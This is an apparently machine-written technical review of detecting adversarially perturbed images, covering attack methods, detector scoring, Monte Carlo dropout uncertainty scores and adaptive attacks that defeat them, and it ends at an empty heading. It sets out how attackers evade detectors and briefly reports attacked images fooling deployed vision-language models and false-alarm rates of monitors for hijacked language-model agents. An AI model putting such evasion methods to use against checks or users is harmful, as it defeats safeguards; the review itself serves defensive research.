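# Detecting adversarially perturbed images with uncertainty estimates and contrastively trained embeddings

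## Attacked images, detectors and how a detector is scored

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each of its classes, such as 0.92 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat". An adversarial example, or attacked image, is a picture that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. To a person it usually looks much like the clean original. Researchers have known of this effect in neural networks since about 2013. Most of the defences they have proposed try to make the classifier answer correctly despite the change. A detector only has to identify that someone has tampered with the image. It gives the image (or a batch or sequence of images) a score and flags it when the score passes a threshold.

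*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that vision-language models have raised the practical stakes of adversarial attacks, because many users trust these models' answers about a picture. The stakes had looked small for years, since a person who wants to defeat a camera can often just put a sticker on the sign. Attacked versions of eight photographs of well-documented historical events led six deployed models to call the event fake, at rates from 37.5% of queries (Claude Opus 4.6) to 100% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview). Given 90 attacked portraits of public figures, four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but they named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22% to 54%. Halving the permitted change to each pixel reduced the rate of naming the attacker's choice to nearly zero, and even at full size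 the perturbation was sometimes plainly visible. When shown a portrait beside its attacked version, three assistants answered that the two were different people but picked out the manipulated one when asked, so the fooled models could detect a trace of the attack, at least with the original there for comparison.

### Why a small change is enough

Each pixel of a colour image holds three values, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software usually divides by 255 before passing them to the network. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most an attacker may change any of these values. A budget of 8/255 lets each stored value move up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) limits most of its experiments to budgets of 16/255 or less, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice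 them at all.

A budget needs a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three in common use. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that differ, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of values, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and moving each by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 but an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three norms matches human perception exactly, but they are conventions that make attacks comparable.

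*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why a 3% change can matter. The model multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the results, w·x. A perturbation η adds w·η to the total. If the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every change raises the total, which grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, n is 150,528. With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the total rises by about 47, although each value has moved by only about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size changes the total far less, because its effects mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

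### The attacks

Their own attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies the argument in one step. A classifier's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. FGSM computes the gradient once and changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss, which turns the image x into x + ε·sign(∇L). Against one network for handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, it produced an error rate of 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%, so low confidence would be a poor way to detect these attacked images.

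The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues takes many small steps instead, and after each step clips the image back to within ε of the original. In their experiments, each step changed pixel values by one level. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure, usually started from a random point within ε of the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD up to 100,000 times on single images and found that the runs ended at similar loss values. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

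The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the nearest image that the model gets wrong, rather than working within a fixed perturbation budget. It minimises the squared ℓ2 distance plus a constant c times a penalty that stays high until the wrong class has the highest score, and it finds a suitable c by repeated search. The setting κ controls how far the wrong class must outscore the others. This makes the attack useful for testing detectors, because the attacker can produce either an image that barely crosses the decision boundary or one that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

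PGD is less reliable than early experiments suggested. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, showed that a badly chosen step size can stall it. They also showed that on a very confident model the gradient of the usual loss can round to zero, so the attack fails and the model looks robust. Their AutoAttack runs four complementary attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a minimum-distance attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It lowered accuracy below the reported figure for all but two of more than 50 published models, and by more than 10% for 13 of them. FGSM or a weakly tuned PGD alone is therefore an easy test for a detector.

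All of these except Square Attack need the model's weights. Query-based attacks need only its outputs. The attacker submits an image, adjusts it according to the output and tries again. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, distinguish score-based attacks, which see the class probabilities, from decision-based attacks, which see only the winning label. The Boundary Attack is decision-based. It starts from a picture of the wrong class and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) speeds up this search by estimating the gradient's direction from the labels alone. Li and colleagues say that an attack usually takes between a thousand and a million queries per image, nearly all of them close copies of one another.

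In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the image on a model they hold and uses it on another that they cannot inspect. This works because models trained separately often make the same mistakes. In 2020, Li and colleagues rated transfer attacks as much less successful than querying the target model, which was a fair judgement for the classifiers of the time. Zhang and colleagues' results, which all come from transfer attacks, show that it no longer holds for deployed vision-language models.

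### What the attacker knows

In their standard form, none of these attacks accounts for a detector. Whether the attacker knows that one exists matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines three levels of attacker knowledge that later work has largely kept. At the lowest level, called an unaware attack, the attacker fools the classifier without knowing that there is a detector. At the middle level, the attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but does not have the trained detector or its exact training data, and so has to build a substitute and hope that an image that evades it also evades the real detector. At the highest level, the attacker has the detector itself, with all its parameters, and can search directly for an image that fools the classifier and keeps the detector's score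 under the threshold. Attacks at the upper two levels are called adaptive attacks.

The levels are ordered by how much the attacker knows, so a result at one level can imply results at others. A detector that misses unaware attacks will miss the others too, and one that withstands an attacker who knows everything about it should also withstand an attacker who knows less. But a high score against unaware attacks, which most detector papers report first, does not show that a detector can withstand adaptive ones.

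### What a detector adds to a classifier

The main alternative to detection is adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself. Mądry and colleagues choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training images, of the largest loss any allowed perturbation δ can cause, or min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]. In practice, the inner maximisation means attacking each training image with PGD, and the outer minimisation means training on the results. Their best CIFAR-10 model classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. The method has withstood adaptive attacks better than nearly any other defence, but Zhang and colleagues note that it scales poorly to large models, protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training, and lowers accuracy on clean images.

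A detector can leave the classifier unchanged and add rejection as a possible outcome. The owner may then refuse to answer, pass the image to a person, or block the account that sent it. This is attractive when the classifier is expensive to retrain or belongs to someone else. Carlini and Wagner describe the turn to detection as a response to repeated failures to classify attacked images correctly. But the detector will also reject some clean images, so a fair comparison with adversarial training has to count errors on clean and attacked images together. Robust accuracy with detection does this by measuring the share of images that are classified correctly when clean and, under every allowed perturbation, are either classified correctly or rejected.

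### Two signals: uncertainty and embeddings

A detector can first look for signs of an attack in the classifier's uncertainty. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that the probability a network gives to its top class tends to be lower when the network is wrong or when the input is unlike its training data. But this signal is crude. One digit classifier in the paper gave pure random noise an average confidence of 91%, and another classifier gave digits attacked with FGSM an even higher average. Detectors based on uncertainty therefore compare the outputs of several plausible versions of the model, or of one model on several disturbed copies of the image. They measure how spread out the averaged probabilities are or how much the outputs differ. The hope is that an attack that causes a confident mistake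 with one set of weights will not cause the same mistake with all the others.

The second signal comes from an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called the image's embedding. Encoders are useful because images with similar content tend to get similar embeddings. The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their magnitudes. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. The encoder that comes up most often is CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. CLIP is trained with a contrastive loss, an objective that rewards similar embeddings for matching items and dissimilar ones for the rest, so that a picture and its caption get similar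 embeddings.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) reports that even imperceptible perturbations shift an image's CLIP embedding, and that the shift grows with the perturbation budget. A simple detector based on the size of this shift performed reasonably, but it relies on all attacks moving embeddings in much the same way. A more basic problem is that a deployed detector receives only the image to be checked, with no clean original to compare it with. Much of the work in designing embedding-based detectors is finding a substitute for that original.

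### Scoring a detector

Whatever signal a detector uses, it gives each image a score and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Two rates describe its performance at a given threshold. The true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, where TP counts the attacked images it flags and FN those it misses. The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of clean images that it flags, where FP counts the clean images it flags and TN those it lets through. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds gives the ROC curve, and the area under it (AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number.

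The AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as one half (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). Suppose three attacked images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The attacked image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

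Most papers on image detectors report the AUROC. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) is typical of careful current practice. It reports the AUROC for detectors trained and tested on the same attack, then for detectors trained on PGD alone and tested on other attacks, and it adds an adaptive test. The second comparison is more informative because a real attacker may not use the attack in the training set.

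The AUROC does not account for how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 images, of which 1,000 are attacked, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%. The detector correctly flags 950 attacked images but also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 clean ones, so only 1.9% of its alarms are real.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
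|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |

The last column is the detector's precision, which in general equals π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR), where π is the share of images that are attacked and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When π is small, precision depends mainly on the false positive rate, and raising the true positive rate from 95% to 100% hardly improves it.

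Researchers in computer security have long known of this problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument about detecting network intrusions, and finds that most machine-learning detectors in that field still have false positive rates of around one in a hundred, with a rare exception at one in a thousand. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) arrives at rates of the same order of magnitude for defences against deceptive calls and messages. If one interaction in a thousand is an attack, and a defence stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99.9% of harmless interactions alone, only 47.4% of its interventions are justified. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a false alarm does, which is small for a second check on a large bank transfer but much greater when a site blocks one in a hundred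 of all the photographs its users upload.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) provides an example from a neighbouring field, detectors that monitor language-model agents for signs of hijacking. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its false-alert rate also depended on the type of harmless case, at 11.8% for ordinary ones and 38.7% for those chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. For images, the hard cases would presumably be blurred, noisy, heavily compressed or odd photographs, and benchmarks made of tidy test sets contain few of these, if any.

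*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision alongside the true positive rate, and computing the area under the ROC curve only up to a false positive rate that an operator could tolerate. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely at those low false positive rates. Few papers on attacked images follow this advice, so when one reports the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate of 5% or 1%, that number deserves more attention than the AUROC.

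## Uncertainty from repeated random passes through a network

Monte Carlo dropout obtains many plausible versions of a classifier from one trained network. Each layer of a network consists of units that compute numbers from the previous layer's outputs. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off random units at every training step, often half of a layer, so that the network does not depend on only a few of them. People normally stop using dropout after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same image through the network many times. Each pass uses a different subset of the units and so gives slightly different class probabilities.

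Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani gave the procedure a theoretical basis by showing that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Under this interpretation, each pass draws a set of weights from the distribution, and disagreement between passes means that the training data did not determine the answer.

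### From random passes to a score

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, turned this into a detector, which works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network T times with dropout switched on, and record the class probabilities p₁, …, p_T. Feinman and colleagues used T = 50.
2. Average them to get the mean prediction p̄.
3. For each class c, compute the variance of its probability over the passes, (1/T)·Σ pᵢ(c)² − p̄(c)², and average this over the classes. The result is the uncertainty U(x).
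4. Flag the image if U(x) is above a threshold τ.

For example, with two classes and only four passes, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 for "dog" have a mean of 0.85 and a variance of 0.0025. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.0925, which is 37 times as large. The probability of the other class is one minus that of "dog", so it has the same variance, and U(x) equals that variance in each case.

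The method needs no retraining if the network already has dropout layers, and it takes less computation than 50 full runs. In the networks that Feinman and colleagues used, dropout came only near the end, after the last pooling layer. The layers before that point give the same output on every pass, so they need to run only once per image. But this means all 50 passes start from the same features, and if an attack has already corrupted those features, the passes can all give the same wrong answer.

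### Why attacked images were expected to look uncertain

Nearly all possible settings of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image look like static. Researchers commonly assume that real photographs occupy a thin, curved region of the space of possible images, called the data manifold. Moving along the manifold can change a cat into a dog through a series of realistic animals, but the true label changes too. An attack changes the predicted label while the picture still shows a cat. Feinman and colleagues inferred that the perturbation must push the image off the manifold. No training images lie there, so training has not forced the different versions of the network to agree.

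They distinguished three places where an attacked image might end up. It may lie far from the region of the class that the network now assigns to it, close to both that region and the decision boundary, or close to that region but well away from the boundary, in a pocket where the network is confident and wrong. Dropout uncertainty should catch images near the boundary, but an image can be far from all the training data of its predicted class and still get a steady prediction. They added a kernel density estimate as a second score for those images.

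This score uses the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer, φ(x), as an embedding of the image. If the network assigns class t to the image, the density is the sum of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²) over the training images xᵢ of class t. Each training image adds a number close to 1 if its activations are near those of the new image and close to 0 if they are far away, and the bandwidth σ sets what counts as near. A low density suggests that the image is adversarial. On a few handwritten digits, Feinman and colleagues tracked the density over successive steps of BIM, the iterative attack of Kurakin and colleagues. The density under the true class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step at which the label changed. Their full detector combined uncertainty and density by logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score. Neither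 score helps much in the pocket case, which Feinman and colleagues acknowledged would be difficult.

Two other 2017 papers reached similar conclusions about uncertainty. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* found that the entropy of dropout networks' predictions kept rising as an attack moved images further from the data. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that several kinds of Bayesian network were uncertain about attacked images, much as they were about images with random noise. However, their attacks were easy ones that used one-step FGSM on handwritten digits.

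### Entropy and mutual information

Variance is a rather ad hoc measure of disagreement. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compared it with measures from information theory. The entropy of a set of class probabilities is H(p) = −Σ p(c)·log p(c), which is 0 when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum for two classes is 0.693. Three quantities follow from it:

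- Predictive entropy, H(p̄), is the entropy of the averaged prediction.
- Expected entropy, (1/T)·Σ H(pᵢ), is the average of the entropies of the separate passes.
- Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy. It measures how much one would learn about the network's weights by being told the image's true label.

A few cases with two classes show how they differ.

| Predictions over the passes | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
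|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass gives (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half give (1, 0), half give (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Every pass gives (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When every pass gives (0.5, 0.5), the versions of the network agree that the image is ambiguous. A scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7 would produce this, and more training data would not remove the ambiguity. When half of the passes give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), the image may be clear, but the training data has not determined how to classify it. Predictive entropy is 0.693 in both cases, so only mutual information distinguishes them. Of the two, only the case where the passes disagree is consistent with an image that has left the manifold.

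Smith and Gal tested how predictive entropy and mutual information differ by blending pairs of digits. They blended some pairs pixel by pixel, which gives a double image unlike anything in the training set. They blended others in the code of an autoencoder, a network trained to shrink images to a few numbers and rebuild them, which gives plausible digits of uncertain class. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend. Mutual information peaked for the pixel blends but stayed roughly constant along the autoencoder blends. A detector that relied on entropy would therefore raise false alarms on any ambiguous but unperturbed image.

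They also explained why the variance score had worked. Replacing log p with p − 1, the first term of its Taylor series around p = 1, turns mutual information into Σ over classes of [(1/T)·Σ pᵢ(c)² − p̄(c)²], which is the variance score multiplied by the number of classes. For passes that alternate between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the summed variances are 0.0200 and mutual information is 0.0201. The approximation is much less accurate for confident predictions, because p − 1 is far from log p when p is near 0. For passes that alternate between (0.999, 0.001) and (0.981, 0.019), the summed variances are about 0.0002 and mutual information is about 0.0050. The two measures still tend to rise and fall together, but a threshold for one cannot be converted into a threshold for the other.

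### Attacks that stop at the boundary and attacks that go past it

The main weakness of all these scores, shown in the last row of the table, is that an image gets a low score whenever it makes the network confident on average, whether or not the answer is right. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, because expected entropy is never negative. If the averaged prediction is (0.99, 0.01), mutual information is at most 0.056, and it only gets that high if 99 passes in 100 give (1, 0) and the remaining one gives (0, 1). Similarly, a probability with mean p̄ has a variance of at most p̄(1 − p̄), which is 0.25 at p̄ = 0.5 but 0.0099 at p̄ = 0.99.

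Attacks produce such confidence as a side effect. Smith and Gal pointed out that continuing to raise a wrong class's probability necessarily lowers the entropy once that class is ahead. How suspicious the image looks therefore depends on where the attack stops. Just past the decision boundary, the complete network gives the wrong class a slightly higher probability, but many of the thinned-out networks still predict the right one, so the passes disagree. Deep inside the wrong class's region, nearly all the thinned-out networks give the same wrong answer.

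Feinman and colleagues had already measured this by running two versions of BIM, one that stopped as soon as the label changed and one that ran for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the original was 0.48 for the first and 2.14 for the second. They also used FGSM, JSMA (an attack that pushes a small number of pixels to their extreme values) and the ℓ0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. They attacked only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The table gives the share of attacked images whose uncertainty was higher than the original's, the share whose density was lower, and the AUROC of the combined detector.

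| Attack | Uncertainty rose, MNIST digits | Uncertainty rose, CIFAR-10 | Density fell, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, MNIST digits | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| BIM, stopped at the boundary | 99.2% | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| BIM, run well past it | 60.7% | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Carlini-Wagner (ℓ0) | 98.5% | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.98 | 0.92 |

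The longer BIM attack lowered the uncertainty of nearly every CIFAR-10 image. A detector that thresholds uncertainty alone would have done much worse than guessing, since it would have flagged the originals first. The AUROC of 0.95 in the same row must have come from density, which fell for almost all of the images. This is the best evidence for Feinman and colleagues' view that uncertainty and density cover different cases. The two scores complemented each other less clearly on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, where the longer attack gave the combined detector its lowest AUROC.

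Over all the attacks, the combined detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The test was stricter than many in that the images the detector was supposed to let through included noisy ones, with random changes as large as the attacks', so the detector could not succeed merely by detecting that pixels had been changed. But the test was lenient in that Feinman and colleagues trained the logistic regression on examples of the same attacks that they tested it on, and all of the attacks were made without knowledge of the detector.

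### Carlini and Wagner's re-test

Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested both scores in their study of ten detectors, using the ℓ2 version of their attack with a wrong label chosen in advance. The density score did badly on CIFAR-10 even though the attacker knew nothing about it. For 80% of the images, the attacked version had a higher density than the original, so by this measure it looked more like a normal member of its class.

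Feinman and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, with density falling for 92.4% of images under the ℓ0 attack. The studies used different attacks and different classifiers. Feinman and colleagues attacked a 12-layer network with 82.6% accuracy on clean images, while Carlini and Wagner attacked a ResNet (a deeper design with shortcuts between layers) with 91.5%. Neither paper shows which difference mattered, but a property that reverses with such changes can hardly be a basic feature of attacked images. On MNIST, density did catch attacks made without knowledge of the detector, and evading it raised the average ℓ2 distance from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing the change.

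Dropout did better. Carlini and Wagner used 30 passes, after finding that any number above 20 gave similar results. With a threshold that flagged fewer than 1% of clean digits, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images on MNIST. When they used their own attack without adapting it to the detector, dropout caught 75% of the images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The 95% is hard to judge because they gave no false positive rate for CIFAR-10. Their attack also produces images close to the decision boundary, where dropout should work best, unless the attacker sets a higher confidence.

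They then attacked the detector directly. Their first attempt treated "attacked" as an extra class whose score rose with U(x), and searched for an image that would get the chosen wrong label instead. The detector still caught 60% of the images, which could have been mistaken for evidence that dropout withstands adaptive attacks. The search failed because the network computes U(x) from its final probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, whereas the attack works well only on the raw class scores from which the network derives those probabilities. No single setting of the attack balanced the two, so gradient descent rarely made progress.

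In the second attempt, Carlini and Wagner drew K fixed random subsets of units, which gave them K deterministic networks. They then minimised the sum of the networks' losses, leaving out U(x), to find one image that all K networks would assign to the chosen wrong class. If K is large enough, new random subsets will nearly always assign the image to that class too, so the variance will be small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

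Successful attacks did require larger changes to the images. On MNIST the average ℓ2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what people can see. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, but from so small a starting distance that it reached only 1.1. Spread evenly over the image, that would change each pixel value by about 5/255, and Carlini and Wagner judged the results entirely imperceptible.

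Images made this way also fooled networks that the attacker had never seen, so keeping the weights secret adds little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained two dropout networks on different parts of the MNIST data and attacked one of them. 90% of the resulting images also fooled the other network, and this rose to 98% with 15% more distortion.

They defeated all ten detectors with adaptive attacks. By their count, five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple datasets. Several had looked good because they were tested against weak attacks or because of quirks in the data. A detector network that read the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was still unaware of the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones. Another detector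 used principal component analysis, a way of re-expressing images through their main patterns of variation. It depended on the border pixels of MNIST images, which are almost always pure black in clean images and slightly grey in attacked ones, and it failed to detect attacks on CIFAR-10.

Even so, Carlini and Wagner rated dropout the most effective of the ten detection methods and the only one they had not completely broken. They reasoned that the randomness forces an attacker to make an image that fools most of the networks dropout might produce, instead of one fixed network. This is nearly the same problem as making an image that transfers to an unknown model, and on CIFAR-10 such images need about four times the distortion of ordinary adversarial images. Dropout thus made an attack with full knowledge about as hard as one without access to the weights. But as long as attacks transfer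 between models, an attacker can fool all the random versions at once. Carlini and Wagner thought a randomised detector might succeed if somebody found a way to stop attacks from transferring, and in 2017 they called this the most promising direction for further work.

### Cats, dogs and gaps in the uncertainty

Smith and Gal examined dropout partly because it was the exception in that study. They moved from digits to photographs of cats and dogs, using a ResNet already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer, while all the convolutional layers, which extract the features, stayed fixed. They ran each image through the network 20 times. The attacks were FGSM, BIM and a version of BIM with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. The detector had to separate attacked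 images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones.

With a budget of 5/255, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.73 against BIM, 0.66 against the momentum attack and 0.56 against FGSM. Doubling the budget changed these figures by no more than 0.03. Predictive entropy from the same passes had an AUROC of only 0.07 against BIM. In 93% of pairs of attacked and clean images, the network had lower entropy, and so was more confident, on the attacked image, as one would expect from attacks that push images well past the decision boundary. A detector could flag unusually confident images instead, but an attacker could stop closer to the boundary.

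An AUROC of 0.73 would be weak for a practical detector. Smith and Gal thought dropout was at fault, and supported this with maps of its uncertainty. They trained an autoencoder to compress MNIST digits to two numbers, so that every point on a two-dimensional map corresponded to an image, and then measured the classifier's uncertainty at each point. The uncertainty looked sensible close to the real digits, but in some regions further away the classifier gave confident predictions for meaningless images, such as a smudge it classified as a "2".

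Smith and Gal attributed this to dropout exploring only a small part of the possible networks. The weights that fit the training data well form many separate clusters, and dropout produces variations within one of them. Networks from other clusters might give different predictions for the smudge, but dropout does not sample them. An attack algorithm that searches for confident mistakes will find these holes. Smith and Gal therefore trained several dropout networks from different random starting points and pooled all their passes. Even a small group of networks filled some of the holes on the map. They did not test whether the group also detected more attacks, and they did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence. They expected better approximations of the full Bayesian model to be harder to fool.

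### Errors in the evidence, and a stronger attack

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, went through the code behind the cats-and-dogs experiment and found three errors.

The first error concerned batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using the average and spread of the current batch of images during training, and should switch to fixed values afterwards. Smith and Gal's code never switched, and it processed clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches, so the scores could reflect which batch an image came from. The second error affected the noisy images. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but the code cut them off at 1, which wiped out most of the picture and left all the noisy images looking alike. The network's uncertainty was very low for these images, so the detector correctly let them through, which raised its AUROC without making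 it better at detecting attacks. The third error weakened the attacks. The network already output probabilities, but the attack software converted them into probabilities again, which flattened them and made the gradients less useful.

When Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, they found no sign of successful detection, and mutual information was no better than predictive entropy. The figure of 0.73 should therefore be disregarded. The errors do not affect the mathematics of entropy and mutual information, or the cap, which follows from the definitions alone.

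They also ran new tests in which they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, discarded the most uncertain ones a percentage point at a time, and averaged the classifier's accuracy on those that remained. If every attack succeeds and the classifier makes no mistakes on clean images, a perfect detector scores 87.5 on this measure, random rejection scores 50, and the worst possible detector, which discards all the clean images first, scores 12.5. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, dropout scored 77.0 under FGSM and 22.9 under PGD, the stronger iterative attack. The FGSM score slightly overstates how well the detector worked, because about a quarter of the FGSM images did not fool the classifier and random rejection would already have scored about 60. Under PGD, the detector discarded mostly clean images and kept the attacked ones.

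This PGD attack was designed only to cause wrong answers, without regard to uncertainty. PGD+, which added 40 steps to lower the uncertainty, reduced the score only a little further, to 19.7. Carlini and Wagner, by contrast, found that dropout caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 that were not designed to evade it. The difference probably comes from where the attacks stop. The Carlini-Wagner attack ends near the decision boundary, whereas PGD uses its whole budget to make the mistake as bad as it can. Feng and colleagues' PGD also followed the gradient of the prediction averaged over ten random passes, which favors errors that hold across passes, much like the attack that had beaten dropout in 2017. It therefore took account of the randomness on which the detector depends, even though it was not aimed at the detector.

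Smith and Gal hoped that a better approximation would do better. In the same tests, Feng and colleagues used a network small enough, at about 100,000 weights, to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that researchers treat as the gold standard for Bayesian networks. Under PGD, it scored 63.2 on MNIST, against 24.6 for dropout, and 47.7 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, against 31.9 for dropout. Smith and Gal were therefore right that dropout is a crude approximation and that this hurts its performance. But Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was only modestly better than random rejection on MNIST and slightly worse than random on Fashion-MNIST, and it is far too slow for networks of a useful size. Alternatives that need less computation build the uncertainty into the classifier during training, for example by making only its last layer Bayesian.

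### Dropout scores since 2025

Researchers still propose dropout uncertainty as a warning sign for attacked images. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) gives the example of a landmine image that the network classified correctly with an uncertainty of 0.222. Under attack, the network misclassified the image, and the uncertainty rose to 0.278 at a perturbation budget of 0.001, 0.434 at 0.01 and 0.555 at 0.05. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that uncertainty rose sharply in a face-attribute classifier under FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks, and recommends using the score to flag suspicious inputs in deployment.

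Both results conflict with what Feng and colleagues found under PGD, but a rise in uncertainty does not by itself establish a detection rate. In the landmine study, the network also classified some clean images correctly but with fairly high uncertainty. Whether a threshold could separate these from attacked images depends on how much the uncertainties of the two groups overlap, which cannot be determined from one image tested at several perturbation budgets.

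Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025) report rejection rates in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*. Their classifier, a ResNet-50, separates AI-generated images from photographs and was right on 99.8% of clean test images. They left dropout on in its final layers, made 20 passes per image and rejected images whose mutual information was too high. They tested unaware FGSM and PGD attacks with budgets that work out to roughly 0.6/255 to 3/255. These changes are small, but at the largest budget PGD made the classifier label all 8,000 generated images as photographs. As in the older experiments, the stronger attack was harder to catch, and mutual information led the system to reject 42% to 51% of the classifier's errors under FGSM but only about 25% under PGD.

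The rejection rates on clean images make this look worse. In the main test, which involved no attack, the same score rejected 72% of the photographs and 82% of the generated images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Yet in the attack tests it rejected none of the correctly labelled images. Either the two tests used different thresholds, or the attacks lowered the network's uncertainty even on images it still classified correctly. If the threshold was the same, the detector was about three times as likely to reject a correctly classified clean image as a successful PGD attack.

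## Uncertainty trained into the classifier, and attacks on the uncertainty score

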